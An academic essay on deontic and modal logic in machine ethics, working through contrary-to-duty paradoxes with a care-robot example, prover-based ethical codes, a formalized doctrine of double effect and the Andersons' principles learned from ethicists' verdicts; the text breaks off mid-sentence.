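# Modal logic in machine ethics, and whether rule-based machines can explain their decisions

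## Obligation in modal logic, and where the standard system fails

Machine ethics studies which moral standards a machine's decisions should meet and how engineers can build those standards in. Part of the field deals with rule-based machines, which make decisions by applying explicit if-then rules to stated facts. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) claimed that a programmer can derive ethical rules for these machines without moral intuition, meaning people's judgements, not derived from a principle, that a particular act is right or wrong. They also claimed that a machine with such rules can explain an action simply by citing the rule behind it and the reasons in the rule's if-part. These claims raise the questions of whether anyone can arrive at ethical rules without moral intuition and whether citing a rule explains a decision.

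Neither question can be answered clearly until we know what a rule means and what follows from it. Hooker and Kim write their rules in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Deontic logic is an offshoot of modal logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) call it the preferred logic for writing down ethical codes for agents. The standard deontic system is short enough to set out in full, but it fails on cases that a care robot could meet on any ward.

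### Necessity, possibility and obligation

Modal logic builds on ordinary propositional logic, where letters such as p and q stand for statements, ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", p ∨ q means "p or q", and p → q means "if p then q". The arrow is weaker than the English "if". Logicians count p → q as false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false, whatever q is. This convention causes much of the trouble described below.

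Modal logic adds the operators □ (necessarily) and ◇ (possibly). Logicians define them using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The worlds accessible from a given world are those that count as alternatives to it. □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇p is true there if p is true at one or more of those worlds. Either operator can be defined from the other, since p is possible just when its negation is not necessary (◇p is ¬□¬p).

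Obligation has much the same structure. Islamic thinkers were drawing the analogy as early as the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), and G. H. von Wright turned it into a symbolic logic in 1951. Let Op stand for "it ought to be that p" (or "it is obligatory that p"), Pp for "it is permitted that p", and Fp for "it is forbidden that p". Any one of the three is enough to define the other two:

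| | in terms of O | in terms of P | in terms of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | Op | ¬P¬p | F¬p |
| p is permitted | ¬O¬p | Pp | ¬Fp |
| p is forbidden | O¬p | ¬Pp | Fp |

Whatever is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional. If obligations cannot conflict, every statement is either obligatory, forbidden or optional, and never more than one of these. This is a natural way to classify a machine's options, and *Deontological Machine Ethics* considers a machine that would sort its possible actions into these traditional categories.

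The analogy with necessity fails at one point, because what is necessary is true, but what is obligatory often does not happen and what is forbidden often does. A logic of duties therefore has to allow for duties being broken.

### The standard system

In standard deontic logic, Op means that p holds in every acceptable possible world. The system contains all the truths of propositional logic, together with the rule that takes one from p and p → q to q. To these it adds two axioms and a rule:

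- The distribution axiom, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- The consistency axiom, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- The necessitation rule: if p is a theorem of the system, then Op is a theorem too.

A model for this logic has a set of worlds, a relation that picks out the worlds acceptable from each world, and a truth value for every basic statement at every world. Op is true at a world w if p is true at all the worlds acceptable from w, Pp if p is true at some of them, and Fp if p is true at none. The only condition on the relation is that each world has at least one world acceptable from it. Furbach and colleagues interpret this to mean that there is always an ideal world, in which all the norms hold.

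Distribution holds in this picture because if p → q and p are both true at every acceptable world, so is q. Consistency holds because if Op and O¬p were both true at w, p and ¬p would both be true at some acceptable world, which is impossible. Necessitation holds because a theorem is true at every world, including the acceptable ones.

Necessitation has the awkward consequence that every logical truth is obligatory, so "nothing is obligatory" can never be true, even in a universe without agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few logicians defend the rule on its merits. Logicians keep it because it places the system in a large and well-understood family of modal logics.

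Distribution and necessitation together yield a further rule, and a great deal hangs on it. If q follows logically from p, then an obligation that p brings with it an obligation that q:

1. p → q is a theorem (assumption).
2. O(p → q) is a theorem (necessitation, from 1).
3. O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) (distribution).
4. Op → Oq is a theorem (from 2 and 3).

Philosophers call this closure under logical consequence, or inheritance. It seems harmless and is often useful. For example, if a robot ought to remind a patient and log the reminder, then it ought to log the reminder. A machine that could not make that inference would follow orders poorly.

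The system is also practical for engineers because existing software can reason in it. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, showed how to translate it into the input format of Hyper, a general-purpose theorem prover. Hyper can then test whether a set of norms is consistent and whether a new norm adds anything to the old ones. In their 2015 experiment, Hyper took about 2.6 seconds to prove that one candidate code for two hospital robots guarantees the best outcome.

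### The robot that misses a reminder

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a four-sentence story that standard deontic logic cannot represent. Chisholm's character Jones ought to go to the help of some neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, and doesn't go. The same structure fits a care robot that has a medicine reminder to give at eight o'clock and can report a missed reminder to a nurse. Let r be "the robot reminds the patient" and a be "the robot alerts the nurse to a missed reminder". Then all of the following might be true on an ordinary morning:

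- The robot ought to remind the patient.
- It ought to be that if the robot reminds the patient, it does not alert the nurse.
- If the robot does not remind the patient, it ought to alert the nurse.
- The robot does not remind the patient.

Put into symbols as directly as possible, the story lets anyone derive a contradiction in a few lines:

1. Or (the duty to remind)
2. O(r → ¬a) (no false alarms)
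3. ¬r → Oa (the fallback)
4. ¬r (the lapse)
5. O(r → ¬a) → (Or → O¬a) (distribution)
6. Or → O¬a (from 2 and 5)
7. O¬a (from 1 and 6)
8. Oa (from 3 and 4)
9. Oa ∧ O¬a (from 7 and 8)
10. ¬(Oa ∧ O¬a) (consistency axiom, contradicting 9)

Yet the story contains no contradiction. The fallback is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone has broken another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* finds such obligations throughout moral and legal life, in apologies, fines, compensation and damage control. Much of what programmers call error handling has the same form, so a logic that can't handle these obligations fails on a large share of any real robot's rules.

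Writing the fallback as O(¬r → a), with the obligation operator on the outside to match the rule about false alarms, removes the contradiction. But since r → (¬r → a) is a truth of propositional logic, closure lets us derive O(¬r → a) from Or, so the fallback adds nothing to the duty to remind. The same proof gives O(¬r → x) for any x, including ¬a. The rule also has no effect when the lapse occurs, because O(¬r → a) and ¬r do not together imply Oa.

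The other option is to move the operator inward in the rule about false alarms, making it r → O¬a. This formula is true simply because r is false, and r → Oa is true for the same reason. Furbach and colleagues used Hyper to test the corresponding three versions of a story about theft and punishment and found the same pattern. One version is inconsistent, and each of the other two has a premise that follows from the rest. They prefer the version with the operator in the then-part of every conditional, because P and P → OQ give OQ. An engineer might well agree, since the rule then fires when its condition comes true. But this version has a problem that the prover's tests do not detect, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity. It yields both Or and Oa, and hence O(r ∧ a), which means that the robot ought to give the reminder and also report it as missed.

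Another quick way out is to drop the consistency axiom and accept that duties sometimes clash, as they do in lines 7 and 8. But for any statement q, a → (¬a → q) is a truth of propositional logic, so Oa and O¬a together yield Oq. One missed reminder then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the original story did not seem to contain a dilemma.

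### The robot that restrains gently

James Forrester's 1984 paradox is a problem for closure itself. In the original, Smith ought not to murder Jones; if Smith does murder Jones, Smith ought to do it gently; and Smith does murder Jones. Héctor-Neri Castañeda called it the deepest paradox of deontic logic, and Joaquin (2023) repeats the label in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Suppose that a confused patient tries to get out of bed. The care robot ought not to restrain the patient, but a sensible designer adds that if it does, it ought to do so gently. Let s be "the robot restrains the patient" and g be "the robot restrains the patient gently".

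1. O¬s (the ban on restraint)
2. s → Og (the rule that limits the harm)
3. s (the robot restrains the patient)
4. Og (from 2 and 3)
5. g → s (restraining gently is restraining, so this is a logical truth)
6. Og → Os (closure, from 5)
7. Os (from 4 and 6)
8. Os ∧ O¬s (from 1 and 7, contradicting the consistency axiom)

Line 7 is worse than line 8. It gives the robot a duty to restrain the patient, and its derivation needs neither the ban in line 1 nor the consistency axiom. The duty comes from a rule meant only to make restraint less harmful. A machine that derived its obligations by proof would include restraint among them.

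Joaquin sets the paradox out a little differently, starting from O(s → g) and reaching line 2 by a principle that takes one from O(p → q) to p → Oq. Joaquin lists this principle as standard, but standard deontic logic does not contain it, and adding it would make "ought" equivalent to "is". If p replaces q, the principle takes one from O(p → p) to p → Op. Since p → p is a logical truth, O(p → p) is a theorem, so p → Op follows, which means that whatever happens ought to happen. The converse, Op → p, follows with the consistency axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* credit this result to a 1994 paper by Smith. The derivation above avoids the problem by starting with the conditional duty in the form s → Og.

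Forrester suspected that closure was at fault, and older examples also give reason to doubt it. In Alf Ross's 1941 example, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Likewise, if a robot ought to remind a patient, closure implies that it ought to remind or sedate the patient, so a robot that sedated the patient could count one obligation as fulfilled. In Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan example, the Samaritan ought to help a man who has been robbed, and closure implies that the man ought to have been robbed.

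Closure is hard to give up because it is built into the semantics. If every acceptable world contains gentle restraint, then every acceptable world contains restraint. To block this inference, a logician has to replace the relation of acceptability with something looser, such as a list, for each world, of the statements that are obligatory there. The weakest version of this approach also blocks the inference from "remind and log" to "log", and the designer must then restore by hand any good inferences that were lost.

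Others keep closure and look for the error elsewhere. Some defenders think the oddity of "mail it or burn it" comes from conversation: nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would bother to say the weaker thing. Joaquin argues that the operator O should apply to commands, and that Forrester's argument is ill-formed because it applies O to descriptions of acts. Part of Joaquin's case is a counterexample to closure, about a dirty room that Amanda cleans. "If Amanda's room is dirty, Amanda cleans it" is no logical truth, though, so closure in standard deontic logic never applied to it. Joaquin also reports that there is no consensus on the right solution, which leaves whoever builds the robot to choose a logic by judgement. (Formal versions of Kant's ethics face a parallel choice about willing, whether someone who wills a thing wills all that follows from it.)

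### Conditional obligation

Both paradoxes involve a duty that applies when another duty has been broken, and combining O with the ordinary arrow → expresses such a duty badly. The usual repair is a new two-place operator, O(q|p), which means "given p, it ought to be that q". Logicians who adopt it treat it as a single unit and do not define it in terms of O and →.

The semantics also changes, because standard deontic logic only divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it cannot distinguish a bad world from a worse one. Bengt Hansson in 1969, and David Lewis after him, ranked worlds from best to worst. O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer (1983) state Lewis's version as a comparison: some world with both p and q must rank above every world with p but not q. The old unconditional Oq is the special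 case in which p is a tautology, so it is true when q holds in all the best worlds overall.

For the robot and its reminder there are four kinds of world to rank, with 1 as the best:

| Rank | Robot reminds patient | Robot alerts nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

The story becomes Or, O(¬a|r), O(a|¬r) and ¬r. Suppose the actual world is at rank 4, where the robot neither reminds the patient nor alerts the nurse. In the best world, at rank 1, the robot reminds the patient, so Or is true. That is also the best world with a reminder, and it has no alert, so O(¬a|r) is true. In the best world without a reminder, at rank 3, the robot alerts the nurse, so O(a|¬r) is true. The actual world has no reminder, so ¬r is true there. All four sentences are true together, so no contradiction follows from them. Oa is false because the best world overall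 has no alert.

The four sentences are also independent, which no rewriting in the standard system achieved. If the worlds at ranks 3 and 4 are swapped, only the fallback fails. If those at ranks 1 and 2 are swapped, only the rule about false alarms fails. Moving the world at rank 3 to the top removes the robot's duty to remind but keeps both conditional duties. If the actual world is the one at rank 1, only the sentence reporting the lapse is false. The ranking comes from outside the logic, and the story does not fully determine it. The world at rank 2, with its needless alert, could go anywhere below the top without changing the truth of any sentence.

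The gentle restraint case works the same way. Worlds with no restraint rank 1, those with gentle restraint rank 2, and those with rough restraint rank 3. O¬s is true, and so is O(g|s), since the best world with restraint is one where it is gentle. But even when the robot does restrain the patient, Og does not follow, so Os cannot be derived.

One trace of the paradox remains. O(s|s) is true, as O(p|p) is for any possible p: given that the robot restrains the patient, it ought to restrain the patient. This holds because the best worlds with restraint in them are worlds with restraint in them. Closure still applies under a given condition, but it does no harm as long as nobody infers from O(s|s) and the fact of restraint that the robot has an unconditional obligation to restrain the patient.

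### What the repair costs

The contradiction went away because an inference went away. Two rules might take one from a conditional duty to a plain one:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

With both kinds of detachment, the robot again has conflicting obligations. Factual detachment gives Oa from the lapse, and deontic detachment gives O¬a from the duty to remind. The ranked semantics supports only deontic detachment. If the best worlds overall are all p-worlds, then they are also the best p-worlds, and q holds in them. Factual detachment has to fail, because together with O(p|p) it would again give p → Op.

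This is a serious problem for a machine. The robot has missed the reminder and has a rule for missed reminders, but it cannot derive in this logic that it ought to alert the nurse. The only unconditional duty about alerting that follows is O¬a, the duty not to alert, which fits a world where the reminder was not missed. Loewer and Belzer make the general point that Op describes what holds in ideal worlds, and that the system cannot express what an agent actually ought to do once someone has violated a duty.

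Other logicians instead kept factual detachment. In Azizah al-Hibri's system, the robot that will miss its reminder ought to alert the nurse, and deontic detachment fails. Loewer and Belzer object that this eliminates a duty that did exist. Before eight o'clock, while the reminder was still possible, the robot ought to have reminded the patient and raised no alarm. Forrester's case strengthens the objection. If facts about the future can trigger duties, and the robot is going to restrain a patient, then it is obligated now to do so gently, even though it could still leave the patient alone.

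A compromise is to detach only when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it. Loewer and Belzer attach times to obligations and count as alternatives only those histories that share the actual past. At five to eight, the robot ought to remind and ought not to alert. At half past eight, it ought to alert because the time for the reminder has gone. The two duties do not conflict because they hold at different times. I expect most engineers would find this natural, and it is probably the best answer for the robot's case.

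Having one duty lapse before the next begins does not resolve every case. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot described a housing estate where there ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog, and there is a dog. These are all standing conditions, so neither duty gives way to the other at any particular moment. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a system that can handle such cases, in which an actual obligation depends on what is settled, given facts that include the agents' decisions. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this makes duties too easy to escape. If a robot's planning software dropped the eight o'clock reminder from the schedule, that alone would replace the robot's duty to remind with a duty to alert, even though it could still give the reminder.

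Detachment can fail even when p is truly settled. Since O(p|p) is true, detaching it for a settled p makes every settled fact obligatory, including restraint that the robot can no longer undo. Carmo and Jones prevent this by detaching a duty only when it can still be either fulfilled or violated. If restraint is under way but how rough it will be is not yet settled, their rule yields a duty to be gentle but no duty to restrain.

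Another problem is that this semantics looks only at the best worlds, and ranks worlds by how good they are without considering how likely they are. In John Horty's example, a gambler with five dollars can bet it and either win five more or lose it. The gambler bets and wins in the best world, so the semantics implies that the gambler ought to bet, whatever the odds. It would also imply that a robot ought to choose a risky action over a safe one if the risky action's best outcome were slightly better.

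Finally, O(q|p) can be true while O(q|p ∧ c) is false. Let p be that the robot misses its reminder, q that it alerts the nurse, and c that the nurse has already reminded the patient in person. The best worlds where p holds may all include an alert, while the best worlds where both p and c hold include none. Sensible rules allow such exceptions, but this means that a rule and the fact that triggers it don't establish an obligation by themselves. Loewer and Belzer conclude that p gives a reason for q that other facts may defeat. Suppose the robot explains an alert by reporting that it missed the reminder and that its rule is to alert the nurse when that happens. Both statements are true, but in this logic it does not follow that the robot ought to have alerted anyone. The explanation also needs the premises that the lapse could no longer be corrected and that nothing else on the ward that morning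 changed which worlds were best.

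## Rules taken from people: chosen codes and ethicists' judgements

Deontic logic is used to work out what follows from a set of duties or a ranking of worlds, but someone has to supply the duties or the ranking. When Hooker and Kim wrote, researchers in machine ethics were getting them from people in two ways. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues wanted human overseers to choose an ethical code and a theorem prover to enforce it. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, trained a program on ethicists' verdicts about particular cases. Hooker and Kim criticize the Andersons' method, which explicitly depends on moral intuition. With a chosen code, checking a proof takes no moral intuition, but the overseers still need some reason to choose that code over another.

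### A code that overseers choose

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should take a significant action only if a prover can show that it is permissible in a deontic logic selected by humans. They prefer proof to testing because a robot that behaved well in every trial may still misbehave in the next one. They don't endorse a particular ethical theory, and would let overseers combine several, for example by using utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and strict prohibitions for mercy killing. Engineers then write the chosen ethical code in logical form and add general truths about time and action, along with local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and waits for people to decide.

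Their worked example takes place in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain whose medication is very costly. R1 could end the first patient's life support without authorization, to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay the second patient's medication to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes, labelled J, J\*, O and O\* (this O names a code and has nothing to do with the obligation operator). The people who set up the example also rank the four possible outcomes:

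| Life support | Pain medication | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| continues | on time | best |
| continues | delayed | bad |
| ended | on time | worse |
| ended | delayed | worst |

Under J, a harsh utilitarian code, R1 ought to end life support. J\* includes J and adds that R2 ought to delay the medication. Under O, R2 ought not to delay the medication. O\* includes O and adds that R1 ought not to end life support. The prover then takes each code in turn and tries to derive the best outcome from it. With O\* the derivation succeeds:

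1. O\* is in force (assumption).
2. O is in force (from 1, since O\* includes O).
3. R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not delayed (from 2).
4. R1 ought to see to it that life support is not ended (from 1).
5. Both robots do what they ought to do (assumption).
6. Life support continues and the medication comes on time (from 3, 4 and 5).
7. The best outcome occurs (from 6 and the ranking).

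The other three codes fail. J and J\* both require R1 to end life support, which rules out the best outcome. O requires nothing wrong, but it gives R1 no duty, so the best outcome is possible under O and yet nobody can prove that it will happen.

The proof relies heavily on line 5, where Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet every "stringent" obligation, one that a robot is obliged to be obliged to meet. They count the duties in the codes as stringent, so the proof shows what happens if the robots comply. Whether a given robot complies depends on its engineering, which would need a separate proof.

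Standard deontic logic has no agents, so the example uses a deontic logic by John Horty in which one can write that a particular agent ought to see to something. Furbach and colleagues nevertheless re-ran the case in standard deontic logic, writing R1's act as an ordinary statement that mentions R1. They also had to state that the ranking holds in every acceptable world so that the prover could connect what the robots do in those worlds with an outcome. To test O\*, they added the statement that some acceptable world lacks the best outcome. Hyper derived a contradiction, so under O\* every acceptable world has the best outcome. The other codes again did not guarantee the best outcome. The proof took about 0.05 seconds, and translating the problem took nearly all the rest of the running time.

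The re-run shows that this example does not need Horty's extra operators, although a harder one might. The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because Hyper proved only that the best outcome ought to occur, not that it will. Standard deontic logic allows the actual world to differ from every acceptable one, so the proof needed no assumption about compliance.

Neither proof gives a reason to prefer O\*. "Best" is a label to the prover, and the people who wrote the example made the moral judgement before the prover ran, when they chose which outcome to label. Their ranking does not mention the five people waiting for organs. If a stern utilitarian moved the label to the outcome in which R1 ends life support and R2 saves the money, the same queries would select J\*. The prover can still show overseers that a code has a gap, as O does, which is useful when a code has hundreds of rules.

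Bringsjord and colleagues raise three difficulties with their method. The first is the contrary-to-duty problem, which arises because the method keeps robots from doing wrong but does not cover situations where a person has already done wrong. The second is speed, although they expect a realistic set to contain no more than about four million formulas, which provers of the time could handle. The third is that the method needs an ethical code. They recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations if ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in plain language.

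They do not discuss a problem with the rule that a robot should stop and ask. If R2 stops working while a committee confers, the patient in pain goes without medication, which O forbids.

### Double effect as a formal test

The hospital codes mention only acts. Many people think that the permissibility of an act also depends on what the agent intends by it, and the doctrine of double effect is the best-known principle of this kind. It concerns acts that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, set out these conditions for such an act to be permissible:

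- The act is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit exceeds some positive threshold, γ.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the act.

They formalized the first four and left the last for future work, because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. Let μ(f, y) be the value of effect f at time y. The net benefit is the sum, over each moment after the act up to a time horizon H, of the values of the effects that the act starts minus the values of those it ends. This total must be greater than γ. The condition on intention is slightly weaker than in the informal version, since the agent has to intend only one good effect, as long as the net benefit stays above γ without the other good effects.

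In the prose, an act passes if it is not forbidden, which suggests that the background facts and rules should not prove a duty to refrain from it. The printed formula has an extra negation. Taken literally, it would pass an act that is provably forbidden and fail one that is provably not forbidden, so the negation is presumably a mistake. Even the corrected version is more lenient than the 2006 proposal, which required a proof that the robot's act was permissible. The corrected version requires only that the act cannot be proved forbidden, so an act that the code's authors never considered will pass this condition.

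To decide whether one effect is a means to another, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove from the background every statement that mentions the things involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer occurs, the first was a means to it. For example, if someone throws a stone at a window, removing the stone leaves the window unbroken, so the throw was a means to the breakage. They concede that the test is imperfect. If someone hits a window with a bat, the test removes the window as well as the bat, so there is no window left to break.

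#### Why the logic needs belief and intention

The doctrine distinguishes between agents who do the same thing with different intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine. An engineer also can't infer intentions from a utility function. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably can't.

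Ordinary logic also handles statements about knowledge, belief and intention badly. Suppose that an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know who owns the knife:

1. The agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. The agent does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe is the owner of the knife.
4. The agent knows that Moe is the killer (from 1 and 3, putting "Moe" for "the owner of the knife").

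Line 4 contradicts line 2, yet lines 1 to 3 can all be true together. The mistake is swapping one name for another inside a statement about what someone knows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore use the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with special operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention. Its obligation operator is conditional, which avoids the contradictions of the standard system. Their prover, ShadowProver, replaces each statement that begins with one of these operators with a single letter before it calls an ordinary theorem prover, so the ordinary prover cannot swap names inside the statement.

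#### What the trolley runs showed

They tested the formal doctrine on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people on a track. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing one person in front of it, which will kill that person. Each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5. To help work out the net benefit, a simulation of about 40 formulas ran each version with and without the act. Each run took around a second or less.

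Switching passed all four conditions, while pushing failed only the condition on means, because the pushed person's body stops the trolley. The prover took 0.57 seconds to check the conditions on prohibition and intention for both versions together, and at most half a second per version to check the condition on means.

These verdicts match the usual ones, and deriving them by program in a couple of seconds is a real technical result. But the input already contained a moral premise, that the agent ought to save the two people on the track. The program derived the agent's intention from that premise, using a rule that an agent intends to fulfil a duty if it has that duty in a situation, believes it has the duty, and knows it is in that situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they would have liked the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises. The input also included the numerical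 values and the list of forbidden acts.

The case for the doctrine of double effect also relies on people's judgements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which participants' choices followed the doctrine regardless of their backgrounds. They also discuss the doctrine of triple effect, which Frances Kamm proposed as a revision because most philosophers approve of some acts that double effect rules out. Kamm's version permits harm that serves as a means, as long as the agent does not intend it.

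*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) also lists uses of the same calculus in modelling virtue ethics and akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Because the calculus can express so many ethical theories, an engineer has to choose between them on other grounds.

### A principle learned from verdicts

The Andersons start with ethicists' judgements and have a program look for the principle behind them. Their approach comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. He offered no formula for settling conflicts between these duties. He thought that the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people have the same role in ethics as observations do in science.

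Hooker and Kim concentrate on one of the Andersons' medical examples. A doctor has prescribed a medicine to be taken at a certain time, which will make the patient a little more comfortable. A machine reminds the patient, who doesn't want to take it then. Should the machine notify the overseer? Three duties are relevant: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it:

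| | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The Andersons take the right answer, "Don't notify", from the work of the biomedical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The scores and the answer together make one training example.

The program learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. For each pair of options, it subtracts one row of scores from the other. Don't notify minus Notify gives (0, −2, 4), an example of a difference that makes the first option preferable. The reverse subtraction gives (0, 2, −4), an example of one that doesn't. The program starts with the rule that any option is preferable to any other, then adds minimum values for the differences. A minimum of −2 for autonomy would exclude the second difference, where autonomy is −4. If one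 set of minimums is not enough, the program adds an alternative set. It stops when the rule covers all the correct preferences and none of the reversed ones.

The Andersons first did this for a closely related dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. They trained the program on four of the 18 cases their scoring allowed, and the rule it learned gave the answers they expected in the other 14. The rule is that the worker should challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. With "notify" in place of "challenge", the rule gives "Don't notify" in the medication case, because the patient loses only a little comfort.

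The Andersons put this rule into EthEl, a reminder system for elderly patients. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could cause, how much good the dose would do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The scores change as the hours pass, and EthEl notifies the overseer once the scores satisfy the rule. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes EthEl as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of scores, but the learned rule is a set of minimums, not a sum. That difference affects one of Hooker and Kim's objections.

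Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, which develops such principles for any field through a dialogue with ethicists. They checked its principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the system's choices with those of ethicists. A good result shows that the program has captured what ethicists think, but not that the ethicists are right, which is what Hooker and Kim dispute.

### Whether ethicists' verdicts are good data

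Their argument against using intuitions as data has three premises. A principle learned from verdicts inherits their errors. People's verdicts about cases vary with morally irrelevant details. Professional ethicists are no better in this respect.

The first premise is true of the Andersons' method. The rule has to fit every training example, so the program cannot dismiss a mistaken verdict as noise. At most, it can expose a contradiction when two cases with the same scores have received opposite verdicts.

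Experimental philosophers had gathered plenty of evidence for the second premise, but nearly all of it came from people without philosophical training. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, this left room for an "expertise defence", the reply that the findings do not apply to trained philosophers. The Andersons take a similar view, believing that long and deep thought about ethics produces expertise and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of dilemmas. Tobia et al. point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less affected by irrelevant factors.

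For the third premise, Hooker and Kim cited a review that, as they acknowledge in a footnote, studied whether ethicists behave as they say people should, rather than studying their intuitions directly. Better evidence was available in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of moral scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which scenario came first. The scenarios concerned double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck (whether chance results affect how much blame someone deserves). If people's verdicts depended only on the facts of a case, they would be the same in either order, but order changed the verdicts in all three groups by similar amounts.

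In a second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) added a test of framing, based on a scenario by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to like the same programme better when it is described as saving 200 of them than when it is described as letting 400 die. According to Schwitzgebel's *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014), the two researchers recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant judged two trolley cases and two cases of the disease type. The philosophers showed substantial effects of both order and framing, no smaller than those in the comparison group. The manuscript, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, reports that philosophers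 who claimed expertise on these issues did no better.

This is strong evidence against the expertise defence for trolley and disease cases. It is weaker evidence against the Andersons, who train their programs only on cases where they think ethicists agree. Verdicts are most likely to shift with order or wording when people are torn, so requiring agreement should exclude many of the unstable ones. It would not remove an error that all ethicists share. The experiments also did not test verdicts on medication reminders.

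The experiments are also a problem for people who would rather start from principles. In the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the scenarios substantially affected which general principles philosophers later endorsed. An overseer who adopts the doctrine of double effect after reading a few trolley cases might have rejected it after reading them in another order. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that Hauser's participants followed the doctrine regardless of the order in which they saw the dilemmas. The two findings are compatible if most people lean towards the doctrine and the order affects how strongly they do.

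Hooker and Kim also argue, less convincingly, that machine ethics should avoid human moral intuition, just as engineers build self-driving cars to avoid the human error that causes so many accidents. But drivers mostly crash because they are tired, drunk or not looking, which is little evidence of how well ethicists judge a case at a desk.

### Silence where experts disagree

A method that learns from consensus has nothing to learn from when ethicists disagree. The Andersons accept this and say that machines should not make decisions in such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. A reminder system facing a disputed case, for example, will either notify someone or not. Hooker and Kim add that the Andersons hope machine ethics will bring breakthroughs on dilemmas ethicists can't resolve, which is hard to reconcile with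 keeping machines away from them.

Anderson and Anderson (2018) argue in *GenEth* that consensus is likely to emerge in many of the areas where people will want to use autonomous systems. This is plausible for medicine reminders, where everyone involved wants the patient to be well, and the Andersons chose biomedical ethics partly because its practitioners agree more than other ethicists do. They also expect to update their principles as ethicists settle further questions. Still, ethicists who agree about an area in general can disagree about particular cases, and a machine on a ward cannot avoid the disputed ones. The Andersons could give it a cautious default for these cases, such as calling a nurse. But in the medication example, calling someone is the option that violates the patient's autonomy, so the choice of default would itself need a moral argument.

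### From "is" to "ought"

Even steady, unanimous verdicts would leave a logical problem. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's principle that no valid argument leads from entirely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. The report that "many people find deception to be unethical" therefore does not establish the moral claim that "lying is unethical". Their cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks, even though the fact that people made such remarks didn't imply that Tay ought to.

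Applied to the medication case, the objection is that the Andersons move from a fact about ethicists to a duty for a machine:

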